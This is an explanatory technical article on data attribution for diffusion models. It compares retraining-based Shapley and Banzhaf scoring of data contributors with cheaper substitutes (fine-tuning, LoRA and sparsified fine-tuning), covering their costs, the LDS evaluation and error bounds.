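# Fine-tuning, LoRA and sparsified fine-tuning as substitutes for retraining in data attribution for generative models

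## What retraining-based attribution measures and why it is expensive

Data attribution is the study of how particular training data shaped a machine-learning model. For generative models, which produce new images, sound or text, one question is how much one artist's paintings improve the pictures a model makes. A company could use the answer to pay the people whose work it trained on, or to find data that makes its model worse.

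Retraining-based attribution is the most direct method, because it retrains the model with some of the data left out to see what changes. An analyst picks many subsets of the data, trains a new model on each, measures the same quantity on every model, and uses the differences to work out a score for each contributor. A contributor is a person or source whose training examples are credited as one unit. The method relies on almost no theory of how neural networks learn, since it tests the effect of removing data by experiment. However, it requires a full training run for each subset, and hundreds of subsets are normal.

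Because retraining takes so much computation, researchers have looked for substitutes. They briefly fine-tune the trained model on each subset of the data, train only small added matrices (low-rank adaptation, or LoRA), or prune many of the model's weights and fine-tune the rest. Judging these substitutes requires understanding what retraining measures.

### One image or the whole model

The main test bed is the diffusion model, the family behind image generators such as Stable Diffusion. To train one, the software takes a training image $x_0$, draws a noise level $t$ at random and blends the image with random noise $\epsilon$:

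$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The factor $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ grows, so $x_t$ goes from an almost clean image to almost pure noise. A neural network with parameters $\theta$ takes $x_t$ and $t$ as input and predicts the noise $\epsilon$. The training loss is the average squared error of that prediction, $\mathbb{E}\,\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2$. To generate a new image, the sampling algorithm starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing a little noise each time.

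Attribution for such a model can aim at two different targets. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models*, take one generated image and give every training image a score for its importance to that image. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *An Efficient Framework for Crediting Data Contributors of Diffusion Models*, attribute a property of the whole model instead: a single number, usually computed over many generated samples. They use three test cases:

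- CIFAR-20 has 10,000 small photographs in 20 classes, and each class counts as the work of one labeller. The property is the Inception Score, which is high when a classifier recognises each generated image clearly and the images as a group cover many classes.
- CelebA-HQ, cut down to 895 portraits of 50 celebrities, has a diversity score as its property. It is the entropy $-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$, where $p_k$ is the share of generated faces that fall in cluster $k$ of 20.
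- ArtBench has 5,000 Post-Impressionist paintings by 258 artists. A predictor rates the beauty of 50 generated pictures, and the property is the 90th percentile of those ratings.

A single image has no diversity, so a per-image score cannot simply replace a score of this kind. Credit also goes to contributors rather than to individual training images. Lin and colleagues point to earlier work in which adding up the scores of individual images gave a different result from the actual effect of removing the group. For example, removing one of two nearly identical photographs changes very little, while removing both may change a lot.

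### Three ways to score a contributor

Write $D$ for the full set of $n$ contributors and $v(S)$ for the model property after training on the subset $S$. The simplest score is the leave-one-out value, the change in the property when one contributor leaves the full data:

$$\phi_i^{\text{LOO}}=v(D)-v(D\setminus\{i\})$$

It needs only $n$ retrained models besides the full one. But it looks at contributor $i$ in just one company, that of everybody else. Two values from cooperative game theory also count what $i$ adds to smaller groups. The Banzhaf value is the plain average over all $2^{n-1}$ subsets that lack $i$:

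$$\phi_i^{\text{Banz}}=\frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

The Shapley value first averages within each subset size and then gives every size equal weight:

$$\phi_i^{\text{Shap}}=\frac1n\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\binom{n-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

We get the same number if the contributors join one at a time and we average what $i$ adds over every possible order.

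Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, write the leave-one-out, Shapley and Banzhaf values as one formula with different weights by subset size. With 20 contributors, the leave-one-out value puts all its weight on the subset of the 19 others. The Shapley value gives each size from 0 to 19 exactly 5%. The Banzhaf value puts about 35% on sizes 9 and 10 combined and almost none on the smallest and largest sizes, because most subsets are middling in size.

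In *What is your data worth?*, Ghorbani and Zou (2019) applied the Shapley value to training data under the name Data Shapley. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (2024) credits Jia and colleagues with doing the same in 2019. Ghorbani and Zou argue for the Shapley value on grounds of fairness. A contributor whose data never changes the property should get zero, two contributors whose data always have the same effect should get the same score, and if the property is the sum of two others, each contributor's score should be the sum of their scores for those two. They object that the leave-one-out value is not an equitable valuation.

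The Banzhaf value also meets these three conditions, so they do not fix the Shapley formula up to a constant, contrary to what Ghorbani and Zou state. Only the Shapley value also meets a fourth condition, efficiency, which requires the scores to sum to $v(D)-v(\emptyset)$, the whole gain from training. Wang and Jia cite an argument that efficiency is unnecessary when only the ranking matters, as in removing bad data. Lin and colleagues want it because they plan to base payments on the scores, and those payments must divide a definite total.

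The Banzhaf value is attractive because its rankings vary less between training runs. Wang and Jia trained an image classifier five times with different random seeds and compared the rankings of individual training images across runs. The average rank correlation was about 0.001 for leave-one-out, 0.038 for Shapley and 0.856 for Banzhaf. Single images are hard to rank consistently, though, because each has a tiny effect on accuracy. A contributor with several hundred images should stand out better from the noise.

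### A worked example

Suppose A and B supply photographs of flowers, C supplies photographs of lorries, and the property is a quality score. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Subset | none | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property | 0 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 10 | 15 | 13 | 15 |

Contributor A adds 9 to nothing, 3 to B alone (10 − 7), 11 to C alone (15 − 4) and 2 to B and C together (15 − 13). With three contributors the Shapley weights are 1/3 for the empty subset, 1/6 for each single contributor and 1/3 for the pair, so A's Shapley value is 9/3 + 3/6 + 11/6 + 2/3 = 6. The Banzhaf value is the plain average, 25/4 = 6.25. The same sums for B and C fill in the rest:

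| Contributor | Leave-one-out | Banzhaf | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6.25 | 6 |
| B | 0 | 4.25 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 5.25 | 5 |
| Sum | 7 | 15.75 | 15 |

Leave-one-out gives B no credit, because A's flowers make up for the loss of B's, and it ranks C first. Yet the model would lose 11 of its 15 points if A and B were both removed. The Shapley value splits the credit for the flowers between A and B, and only the Shapley column adds up to the property of the full model.

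### Estimating Shapley values from a sample of subsets

Three contributors make eight subsets, and twenty make over a million. In practice an analyst samples. The usual estimator in this field is KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) to explain a model's predictions, with input features in the place that contributors have here. It rests on a mathematical fact: the Shapley values are the coefficients of a particular weighted linear regression. The regression predicts $v(S)$ from a list of zeros and ones that records who is in $S$, and each subset has the weight

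$$\mu(S)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

For the empty and the full set this weight is infinite. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) sets out, the regression therefore treats those two as hard constraints that the fit must meet exactly. For the others, one draws $M$ subsets $S_1,\dots,S_M$ with probability proportional to $\mu$, trains a model on each and solves

$$\min_{\beta}\ \frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\Big(v(\emptyset)+\sum_{i\in S_j}\beta_i-v(S_j)\Big)^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{i=1}^{n}\beta_i=v(D)-v(\emptyset)$$

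The regression has a closed-form solution, so solving it takes negligible time. In the example above, all six middle subsets happen to have equal weight, and the fit over them returns the exact Shapley values of 6, 4 and 5. The fit still predicts some subsets badly. For A and C together it predicts 11, but the property was 15. A Shapley value summarises a contributor's average effect, so it can be exactly right even when no sum of scores describes the model well.

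Two features of the method affect its cost. Each retrained model is used to estimate all $n$ scores, whichever contributors are in its subset. The sampled subsets also tend to be very small or very large. With 20 contributors, nearly 30% of them contain either a single contributor or all but one, while about 3% contain exactly ten.

*Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2020) studied how quickly the estimate converges when attributing to input features. Almost all of the error came from the random sampling of subsets, and very little from bias. For a variant that could be analysed fully, the variance falls in proportion to $1/M$, so halving the typical error takes four times as many subsets. Sampling each subset together with its complement (everything the subset leaves out) sped up convergence, even after counting the extra evaluations. This helps in retraining-based attribution, where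 each evaluation is a full training run.

### The linear datamodeling score

The true Shapley values are unknown for real data, so researchers check attribution scores by how well they predict the results of new retraining runs. The standard check grew out of *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022), which trained hundreds of thousands of image classifiers on random subsets of a dataset. For each test image, it fitted a linear regression to predict the classifier's output from which training images were in the subset. On new subsets of the same kind, the predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the expected outputs. This is the best evidence that adding up scores is a sensible way to predict a model's output, although it comes from classifiers and from outputs on single images.

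Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, turned the idea into a test for any attribution method, the linear datamodeling score or LDS. In the version for contributors, one draws random subsets $S_1,\dots,S_m$ that each hold a fixed fraction $\alpha$ of the contributors and trains a model from scratch on each. The LDS is the rank correlation between the measured properties and the summed attribution scores:

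$$\text{LDS}=\rho\Big(\{v(S_b)\}_{b=1}^{m},\ \Big\{\sum_{i\in S_b}\phi_i\Big\}_{b=1}^{m}\Big)$$

Here $\rho$ is Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, −1 when one reverses the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. Papers often report it as a percentage.

The invented example gives a miniature LDS on its three subsets of size two:

| Subset | Measured property (rank) | Sum of Shapley values (rank) | Sum of leave-one-out values (rank) |
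|---|---|---|---|
| A, C | 15 (1) | 11 (1) | 7 (1) |
| B, C | 13 (2) | 9 (3) | 5 (2) |
| A, B | 10 (3) | 10 (2) | 2 (3) |

Spearman's formula is $1-6\sum d^2/(m(m^2-1))$, where $d$ is the difference between a subset's two ranks. For the Shapley values it gives 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. For the leave-one-out values it gives a perfect 1, as expected, because they were computed from these same three subsets.

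Three subsets are far too few for a real test, but even exact Shapley values can have an LDS below 1. The LDS measures how well summed scores predict the ranking of models at one subset size, not how close the scores are to the Shapley values. Random variation between training runs lowers the highest achievable LDS further. To avoid relying on a single size, Lin and colleagues test at $\alpha$ = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, with 100 held-out subsets at each size.

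### The cost of retraining

The cost of retraining-based attribution is a short product:

$$\text{cost}=M\times(\text{time to train one model}+\text{time to generate its samples})$$

The bracketed term is a natural unit of compute. One retraining unit is the compute needed to retrain one full model on a subset and generate the samples used to measure its property.

Lin and colleagues report that computing Shapley values by retraining on eight GPUs takes 4.3 days for CIFAR-20, 10.4 for CelebA-HQ and 17.1 for ArtBench. On a single GPU, these would take about 34, 83 and 137 days. Their substitute, which prunes the model and then fine-tunes it briefly on each subset, takes less than a day for each dataset. The CIFAR-20 total matches retraining on 500 subsets at an average of 98.2 minutes each, or 49,100 minutes of GPU time split across eight GPUs. The CelebA-HQ total is also consistent with 500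 subsets, and the ArtBench total with 1,000.

Training takes 77.4 of those 98.2 minutes, and generating images takes the other 20.8. Generation takes this long because the Inception Score here needs 10,240 images and each requires 100 denoising steps, which makes about a million passes through the network. Training runs for 20,000 steps on 64 images each, or 1.28 million forward passes, each followed by a backward pass to compute gradients. As a rule of thumb, a backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward pass, so training should take 3.75 times as long as generation, close to the measured ratio of 3.7. A substitute that speeds up only training therefore doesn't reduce the generation time, which is about a fifth of the total. With ArtBench's 50 images per model, generation takes a negligible share of the time.

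Sampling subsets makes this attribution feasible. Computing exact Shapley values for the 20 contributors of CIFAR-20 would require all 1,048,576 subsets, which would take the same eight GPUs 24 years. For the 50 celebrities, it would take about 64 billion years.

These models are also very small by commercial standards. Lin and colleagues cite training times of hundreds of GPU-days for a large diffusion model, and about five GPU-days to generate the 50,000 images needed for a common quality metric. At that rate, generating images for 500 subsets would take 2,500 GPU-days, in addition to the training time.

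Ilyas and colleagues could train 300,000 classifiers on random halves of CIFAR-10 because each took 17 seconds on one GPU, or about 59 GPU-days in total. Training the same number of CIFAR-20 diffusion models, at 98.2 minutes each, would take 56 years of GPU time. However, attribution for the diffusion model needs far fewer retrained models because its regression has 20 unknowns, one for each contributor, rather than 50,000.

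### Why gradient methods do not remove the need

A whole family of methods avoids retraining by calculating what it would have done. The oldest of them, influence functions, starts from the finished model and works out how its parameters would shift if one training example counted slightly less. In the notation of Park and colleagues, the score of training example $z_i$ for a model output $f$ is

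$$\nabla_\theta f^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z_i)$$

where $L$ is the training loss and $H$ is the matrix of its second derivatives. For a large network that matrix is too big to compute, let alone invert. Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues (2024), in *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models*, replace it with a structured approximation, layer by layer. Park and colleagues' own method, TRAK, compresses the gradients by random projection and treats the network as a much simpler model, for which good formulas exist. D-TRAK, from Zheng and colleagues, adapts TRAK to diffusion models. All of them need one trained model, or at most a handful.

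According to Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, calculating gradients for every example at many noise levels can still take nearly as much compute as training the model.

Nobody can tell whether such a calculation is right without retraining some models. All four of these groups test their methods that way, either by the LDS or by removing the top-scoring examples and training again. With D-TRAK, Zheng and colleagues got better scores by differentiating the squared size of the predicted noise instead of the training loss that the theory called for. On generated images from one small dataset, the LDS rose from 15.5% to 23.9%. They have no satisfactory explanation for this and call the choice theoretically unjustified, so their only reason to prefer it was the comparison with retrained models.

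The other difficulty is what gradient methods measure. Most of those for diffusion models estimate a change in the training loss, and Liu and colleagues object that the loss can change without changing what the model generates. Their own method measures the change in the model's denoising directly, but still for one generated image at a time. Properties of many images, such as the diversity of a thousand faces or the aesthetic quality of the best tenth of a batch, are even further from what these methods measure.

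To attribute model-level properties to contributors, Lin and colleagues averaged the per-image scores over many generated images and added them up by contributor. At $\alpha$ = 0.5, TRAK had an LDS of 8% on CIFAR-20, 3% on CelebA-HQ and −8% on ArtBench, and D-TRAK had 11%, −27% and 11%. On ArtBench, averaging the aesthetic scores of each artist's own paintings reached 25%. The comparison slightly disadvantages TRAK, which can average over several trained models but had only one here, and neither method was designed for properties of a whole model. Still, a negative LDS means that the scores tended to rank the retrained models in reverse order.

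## How the three substitutes work and which costs they cut

Training an image generator from random weights takes thousands of steps, and much of that work is the same for every subset because the network always has to learn to remove noise and draw edges and textures. The model trained on the full data can already do this, so all three substitutes start from it and train briefly on the subset's images. The aim is a model whose Inception Score, or other property of interest, is close to that of a model retrained from scratch on the same subset.

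### Fine-tuning

Write $\theta^*$ for the weights of the finished model. To approximate $v(S)$ for one subset $S$ by fine-tuning, an analyst does the following:

1. Copy $\theta^*$.
2. Draw a batch of images from the contributors in $S$, add noise to them and take one gradient step on the usual training loss.
3. Go on drawing batches until the model has taken $k$ gradient steps.
4. Generate samples from the result and compute the property.

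Fine-tuning on the next subset starts again from $\theta^*$. All the saving comes from keeping $k$, the number of fine-tuning steps, small. Lin and colleagues retrained their CIFAR-20 model for 20,000 steps on each subset but fine-tuned it for only 1,000.

This procedure removes the influence of the other contributors' images only indirectly, as new gradient steps overwrite what the model learned from them. With $k=0$, every subset would get the same value as the full model, and with a very large $k$, the procedure would take as much compute as retraining. A fixed $k$ also gives smaller subsets more passes over their data. At 64 images a step, 1,000 steps amount to 128 passes over the data of a single contributor with 500 images, but only about seven passes over the data of 19 such contributors.

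Machine unlearning means making a model behave as if it had never seen certain data. Some unlearning methods use the excluded data itself, for example by gradient ascent, which raises the model's loss on that data. *GUDA* (2026) also replaces retraining with brief extra training, but for attribution of single images. It starts from the original model and estimates how leaving out one group of training examples would have affected a particular generated image.

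### LoRA

With low-rank adaptation, the analyst freezes the finished model's weights and trains a small correction to them. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a matrix $W$ with $m$ rows and $n$ columns. The adapted layer uses

$$W'=W+BA$$

where $B$ is $m\times r$, $A$ is $r\times n$, and the rank $r$ is much smaller than $m$ and $n$. The matrix $B$ normally starts at zero, so before the first step the adapted network is identical to the finished model. The analyst then trains $A$ and $B$ on the subset for $k$ steps and generates samples as before.

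LoRA trains far fewer weights than the original matrix contains. A 512 × 512 matrix has 262,144 weights. At rank 8, $B$ and $A$ have 4,096 each, so LoRA trains 8,192, or 3.1% as many.

The compute does not fall by anything like 97%, however. Multiplying a batch of $b$ inputs by $W$ takes about $2bmn$ operations, since each of the $bm$ outputs needs $n$ multiplications and $n$ additions. A training step on the layer involves three products of this size:

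| Part of a training step | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | $2bmn$ | $2bmn+2br(m+n)$ |
| Gradient for the layer's input | $2bmn$ | $2bmn+2br(m+n)$ |
| Gradient for the trained weights | $2bmn$ | $2br(m+n)$ |
| Total | $6bmn$ | $4bmn+6br(m+n)$ |

LoRA avoids only the gradient for $W$. The input still has to pass through $W$ on the way forward, and the gradient has to pass back through it to reach the adapters in earlier layers. Dividing the two totals gives the compute of a LoRA step relative to a full one:

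$$\frac{4bmn+6br(m+n)}{6bmn}=\frac23+\frac{r(m+n)}{mn}$$

For the 512 × 512 layer at rank 8, this is 0.70, so LoRA saves 30%. It can save at most a third, and for a square layer it saves nothing once the rank reaches a sixth of the layer's width, about 85 here. The same count applies to convolutions, the usual layers in image networks, because a convolution applies one small linear layer at every position in the image.

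LoRA saves much more memory and storage. Lin and colleagues train their CIFAR-20 and CelebA-HQ models with Adam, which keeps two running averages for every weight it trains. With LoRA, it needs them only for $A$ and $B$. Storage matters if the analyst wants to keep the models and measure another property later. At four bytes per weight, 500 copies of the 274-million-parameter CelebA-HQ model take up about 550 gigabytes, while 500 adapters at 3% of its size would take up about 17. Lin and colleagues do not report the rank they used when testing LoRA as a substitute, so the exact saving in their experiments is unknown.

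### Sparsified fine-tuning

Lin and colleagues' own method shrinks the network before any fine-tuning on subsets begins. The analyst does two things once, however many subsets there are:

1. Prune the finished model, removing the parts with the smallest weights.
2. Train the smaller network on the data of all the contributors until its quality recovers. Call the result $\tilde\theta^*$.

For each subset, the analyst then copies $\tilde\theta^*$, fine-tunes it on $S$ for $k$ steps and generates the samples with the small network.

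Pruning a trained model can produce a good small network in fewer additional steps than training one from scratch. *Structural Pruning for Diffusion Models* (Fang, Ma and Wang, 2023) compared the two approaches on a CIFAR-10 model of the same size as the CIFAR-20 one. It measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better models. The original model had an FID of 4.19 after 800,000 training steps. After pruning by weight size and another 100,000 steps, the smaller network reached 5.48. A network of the same shape trained from scratch had an FID of 9.88 after 100,000 steps and needed all 800,000 to reach 5.39. Pruning therefore keeps most of what the large model has learned, although in this experiment the smaller network did not fully recover the original's quality.

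Restoring quality adds little time to attribution because the analyst does it only once. Even if it took 77 minutes, as long as retraining the whole CIFAR-20 model, that would add only about nine seconds for each of 500 subsets.

The settings in Lin and colleagues' experiments were:

| Dataset | Parameters before pruning | After pruning | Steps to retrain | Fine-tuning steps per subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
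| CIFAR-20 | 35.7 million | 19.8 million | 20,000 | 1,000 |
| CelebA-HQ | 274 million | 70.9 million | 20,000 | 500 |
| ArtBench | 5.1 million | 2.6 million | 200 passes over the data | 200 |

On the full ArtBench data, 200 passes take about 15,600 steps. The ArtBench parameter counts cover only a LoRA adapter, because the model studied there is Stable Diffusion with an adapter trained on the paintings.

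The method first appeared in a 2024 workshop paper by Lu, Lin and Lee, *Efficient Global Data Attribution for Diffusion Models*, which called it "sparsified unlearning" and used it to attribute a model's FID to individual CIFAR-10 training images. They reported that datamodels fitted this way had a better LDS than datamodels fitted with plain retraining. An early draft of the later paper, titled *Efficient Shapley Values for Attributing Global Properties of Diffusion Models to Data Groups*, replaced datamodels with Shapley values and individual images with groups, and introduced the name "sparsified fine-tuning". The version published in 2025 calls the groups contributors and adds a theoretical analysis. The order of the steps comes from unlearning research, where the slogan is "prune first, then unlearn".

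### Whole channels or single weights

How much time pruning saves depends on what it removes. If it sets individual weights to zero, the matrices keep their shape, and a GPU takes as long to multiply by the zeros as by any other number. *Applying the SCOP Algorithm*, a tutorial for the machine-learning framework MindSpore, says this kind of pruning brings little benefit on ordinary GPUs and CPUs. Removing whole channels deletes rows and columns, which leaves smaller matrices that any hardware can multiply faster.

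Lin and colleagues' description sounds like the removal of single weights. They write that they remove weights by magnitude and cite work by Han and colleagues that prunes individual connections. But their parameter counts point to whole channels. The early draft gives pruning ratios of 0.3 for CIFAR-20 and 0.5 for CelebA-HQ. Deleting a fraction $p$ of the channels shrinks both the inputs and the outputs of most layers, so about $(1-p)^2$ of the weights survive:

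| Dataset | Ratio | Left if single weights go | Left if channels go | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-20 | 0.3 | 25.0 million | 17.5 million | 19.8 million |
| CelebA-HQ | 0.5 | 137 million | 68.5 million | 70.9 million |

The reported counts should be slightly above the channel estimate, because some sizes are fixed: a colour image always has three channels, for instance.

The work of Fang and colleagues is a closer match. They remove whole channels and go from 35.7 to 19.8 million parameters, exactly the figures for CIFAR-20. The instructions for their code, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Diff-Pruning* (2023), use a ratio of 0.3 for this type of model and offer weight magnitude as a way to choose the channels. Lin and colleagues therefore most likely ranked channels by the size of their weights and removed the lowest-ranked ones whole. For ArtBench, the method can't be inferred from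 the parameter counts, because removing half the adapter's weights and halving its rank would both leave half its parameters.

Removing channels reduces the computation in both the forward and backward passes. In Fang and colleagues' model, one forward pass falls from 6.1 to 3.4 billion multiply-add operations, or by 44%. Generating an image consists of repeated forward passes, so its computation falls by the same proportion. LoRA does not reduce the computation for generating images, because the network is still its original size after the analyst adds $BA$ to $W$.

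### Measured time per subset

Lin and colleagues report the average time in minutes for one subset, as training time plus the time to generate the samples and measure the property:

| Method | CIFAR-20 | CelebA-HQ | ArtBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 77.4 + 20.8 = 98.2 | 213.4 + 26.5 = 239.9 | 190.6 + 6.4 = 197.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 6.06 + 18.9 = 25.0 | 17.5 + 27.0 = 44.5 | 4.4 + 6.4 = 10.8 |
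| LoRA | 4.21 + 19.0 = 23.2 | 5.5 + 26.7 = 32.2 | – |
| Sparsified fine-tuning | 4.37 + 14.0 = 18.4 | 11.0 + 11.9 = 22.9 | 4.5 + 6.1 = 10.6 |

Once training is short, generation takes most of the time. On CIFAR-20, it takes 21% of a retraining run, 76% of a fine-tuning run, and 14.0 of the 18.4 minutes of a sparsified fine-tuning run. On ArtBench, it takes more than half the time under either substitute, even though only 50 images are needed per model.

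Generation time limits what a faster training method can achieve. Even if fine-tuning the full-size CIFAR-20 network took no time, generating images for one subset would still take 18.9 minutes, longer than sparsified fine-tuning takes in total. On CelebA-HQ, generation with the full network takes 27.0 minutes, while sparsified fine-tuning takes 22.9 minutes in total. Of the three substitutes, only sparsified fine-tuning reduces generation time, because it prunes the network. An analyst could also generate fewer images or use fewer denoising steps, but that would speed up every method, and fewer images would make the measured property noisier.

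For CIFAR-20, counting operations explains the measured times fairly well. The unit is one forward pass of one image through the full network, and the count assumes that a training step takes three units per image with full training and two with LoRA. Generating the samples then takes 1.02 million units. The pruned network needs 56% as much computation for each of these operations, the ratio that Fang and colleagues measured.

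| Method | Training (million units) | Generation (million units) | Expected speed-up | Measured speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 3.84 | 1.02 | 1 | 1 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.19 | 1.02 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| LoRA | 0.13 | 1.02 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Sparsified fine-tuning | 0.11 | 0.57 | 7.2 | 5.3 |

LoRA cuts a third from a part of the cost that is already small, so it reduces the total by only about 5%. The pruned network is faster than the full one but not as fast as it should be. One plausible reason is that thinner layers on 32 × 32 images do not keep a GPU fully occupied.

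On CelebA-HQ, the same calculation gives a speed-up of about 20 times over retraining, but the measured speed-up is 5.4. Generating 1,024 images should take about as long as 500 steps of fine-tuning. At the speed of the retraining runs, those 500 steps would take 5.3 minutes, yet fine-tuning took 17.5. Something other than gradient steps must account for the other 12 minutes, perhaps loading data, saving models or running on slower hardware (Lin and colleagues list three types of GPU for their experiments).

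So these timings are a poor test of how much LoRA saves. On CIFAR-20, training time fell from 6.06 to 4.21 minutes, or 31%, close to the predicted third. The match may be partly luck, because 1,000 steps at the retraining speed would take only 3.9 minutes, and the rest of the 6.06 minutes is also overhead. On CelebA-HQ, training time fell from 17.5 to 5.5 minutes, or 69%, twice the maximum saving that the operation count allows. LoRA may have avoided some of the overhead, for instance by saving smaller files, or it may have run for fewer steps.

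Pruning on CelebA-HQ also cuts generation time by less than it cuts the network's weights (56% versus 74%). The model is a latent diffusion model, so it removes noise from a compressed version of the image and then uses a separate decoder to turn the result into pixels. The decoder probably stayed at full size.

Sparsified fine-tuning was also much faster than retraining in more recent measurements, but the split between training and generation time varies. Lu, Gadgil and colleagues (2026), in *SurrogateSHAP*, timed it again on CIFAR-20 with a different model, which generates images of a requested class. Retraining took 234.4 minutes per subset and sparsified fine-tuning took 27.4, making it 8.5 times faster. Their own method generates images from the finished model without training for each subset, so its 10.7 minutes is roughly how long generation takes. Most of the 27.4 minutes therefore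 went on training this time. They used 50 denoising steps per image where Lin and colleagues had used 100, which makes generation faster for any network.

### Two uses of LoRA

LoRA has two roles in these experiments. On CIFAR-20 and CelebA-HQ, it is a substitute for retraining. Lin and colleagues trained all the weights of the denoising network from scratch, and training an adapter is a quick way to imitate doing that again. On ArtBench, they used LoRA to make the model under study. They started with Stable Diffusion, which its developers had already trained on a huge collection of images, and trained a rank-256 adapter on the Post-Impressionist paintings.

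Retraining on an ArtBench subset therefore means throwing away the adapter and training a new one on the chosen artists' paintings. Stable Diffusion's weights never change. Fine-tuning continues training the existing adapter for 200 steps, and sparsified fine-tuning prunes the adapter first. The table has no LoRA entry for ArtBench because every method in that column already trains an adapter.

Pruning achieves so little there because it cut the adapter from 5.1 to 2.6 million parameters but left Stable Diffusion at full size, and each denoising step has to run through the whole model. With pruning, generation time falls from 6.4 to 6.1 minutes and training time rises from 4.4 to 4.5 minutes, so almost all of the 18.6-fold speed-up over retraining comes from taking fewer training steps.

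It also changes what the attribution scores mean. An artist's score measures what the paintings added to a model that could already generate paintings. If Stable Diffusion's original training data included the same artist's work, removing that artist from the adapter's data would leave this earlier influence in place, so the scores don't measure how much the artist contributed to Stable Diffusion itself.

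Lu and colleagues' larger example is Fashion-Product, which has 4,468 product photographs from 100 brands. The model is FLUX.1, a large text-to-image generator, with an adapter of rank 128, and training on a subset means training such an adapter. Sparsified fine-tuning took 54.3 minutes per subset and training a new adapter took 105.2, so sparsified fine-tuning was only 1.9 times as fast. Their method without training took 35.2 minutes, so generation probably takes up about two-thirds of the 54.3 minutes, and pruning the adapter barely reduces generation time.

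Papers that use the same dataset can still use different reference models. For ArtBench, Lu and colleagues report training all the weights of Stable Diffusion on each subset, whereas Lin and colleagues trained only an adapter. Yet the instructions in Lu and colleagues' code repository, suinleelab's *SurrogateSHAP*, describe LoRA training for ArtBench too. The LDS uses the measured properties of the retrained models as ground truth, so comparing the two papers' LDS results on ArtBench requires knowing which models each paper counted as retrained.

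## What theory says about the error of a substitute

Lin and colleagues prove two propositions about the error of sparsified fine-tuning, one for a single subset and one for Shapley values. Both need assumptions that real diffusion models do not meet. One of these assumptions also excludes the main concern about fine-tuning, which is that a model already trained on a contributor's images may keep traces of them.

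### The error on one subset

Write $v(S)$ for the property of the best full-size network for subset $S$, $\tilde v(S)$ for that of the best pruned network, and $\tilde v_k(S)$ for that of the pruned network after $k$ steps of fine-tuning. Proposition 1 assumes the following:

- The training loss on $S$ is convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never runs below the graph. Such a loss has no separate valleys in which training could get stuck.
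- The loss is smooth: moving the weights by a distance $d$ changes its gradient by at most $L\cdot d$. The learning rate $\alpha$ is at most $1/L$.
- The properties of the best pruned and the best full network differ by at most $G$, on average over the random noise from which the models generate their images.

It then follows that

$$\mathbb{E}\,|\tilde v_k(S)-v(S)|\le G\quad\text{as }k\to\infty$$

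The proof splits the error in two:

$$|\tilde v_k(S)-v(S)|\le|\tilde v_k(S)-\tilde v(S)|+|\tilde v(S)-v(S)|$$

The second part is at most $G$ by assumption. The first part comes from stopping early, and a textbook result on gradient descent takes care of it. Each step reduces the squared distance to the best weights, and on a convex, smooth loss the excess loss after the step is at most that reduction divided by $2\alpha$. The reductions cannot add up to more than the squared distance at the start. So after $k$ steps

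$$\ell(\tilde\theta_{S,k})-\ell(\tilde\theta^*_S)\le\frac{\|\tilde\theta^*-\tilde\theta^*_S\|^2}{2k\alpha}$$

where $\tilde\theta^*$ is the pruned model before fine-tuning on the subset, $\tilde\theta_{S,k}$ is the same model after $k$ steps, and $\tilde\theta^*_S$ is the best pruned model for $S$. The right-hand side shrinks to zero as $k$ grows. Lin and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned weights reach the best ones, which leaves only $G$.

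The size of $G$ is also an assumption. Lin and colleagues appeal to the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network contains a much smaller one that can perform as well. Fang and colleagues' pruned CIFAR-10 model produced images almost as good as the original's, so $G$ is probably small but not zero.

Plain fine-tuning involves no pruning, so $G=0$ and by the same argument its error would vanish. The argument does not cover LoRA, because multiplying $B$ by $A$ destroys convexity. For example, if a single weight $ba$ should equal 1 and the loss is $(ba-1)^2$, the loss is 0 at $a=b=1$ and at $a=b=-1$, but 1 at their midpoint, $a=b=0$. On ArtBench the model under study is a LoRA adapter, so convexity fails there even for retraining.

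### From one subset to Shapley values

Proposition 2 needs a stronger version of the third assumption. Let $C$ bound the expected value of the largest gap between the best pruned and the best full network over all $2^n$ subsets. Then, as $k\to\infty$, the vector of Shapley values from sparsified fine-tuning, $\tilde\phi$, satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\phi-\phi\|_2\le 2\sqrt n\,C$$

The proof treats a contributor's Shapley value as a weighted sum of $v(S)$ over all subsets $S$. Subsets that include the contributor have positive weights that sum to 1, and the others have negative weights that sum to −1. If every $v(S)$ is off by at most $C$, the Shapley value is off by at most $2C$. For $n$ contributors, the length of the error vector is at most $2C\sqrt n$, or about $8.9\,C$ for the 20 contributors of CIFAR-20.

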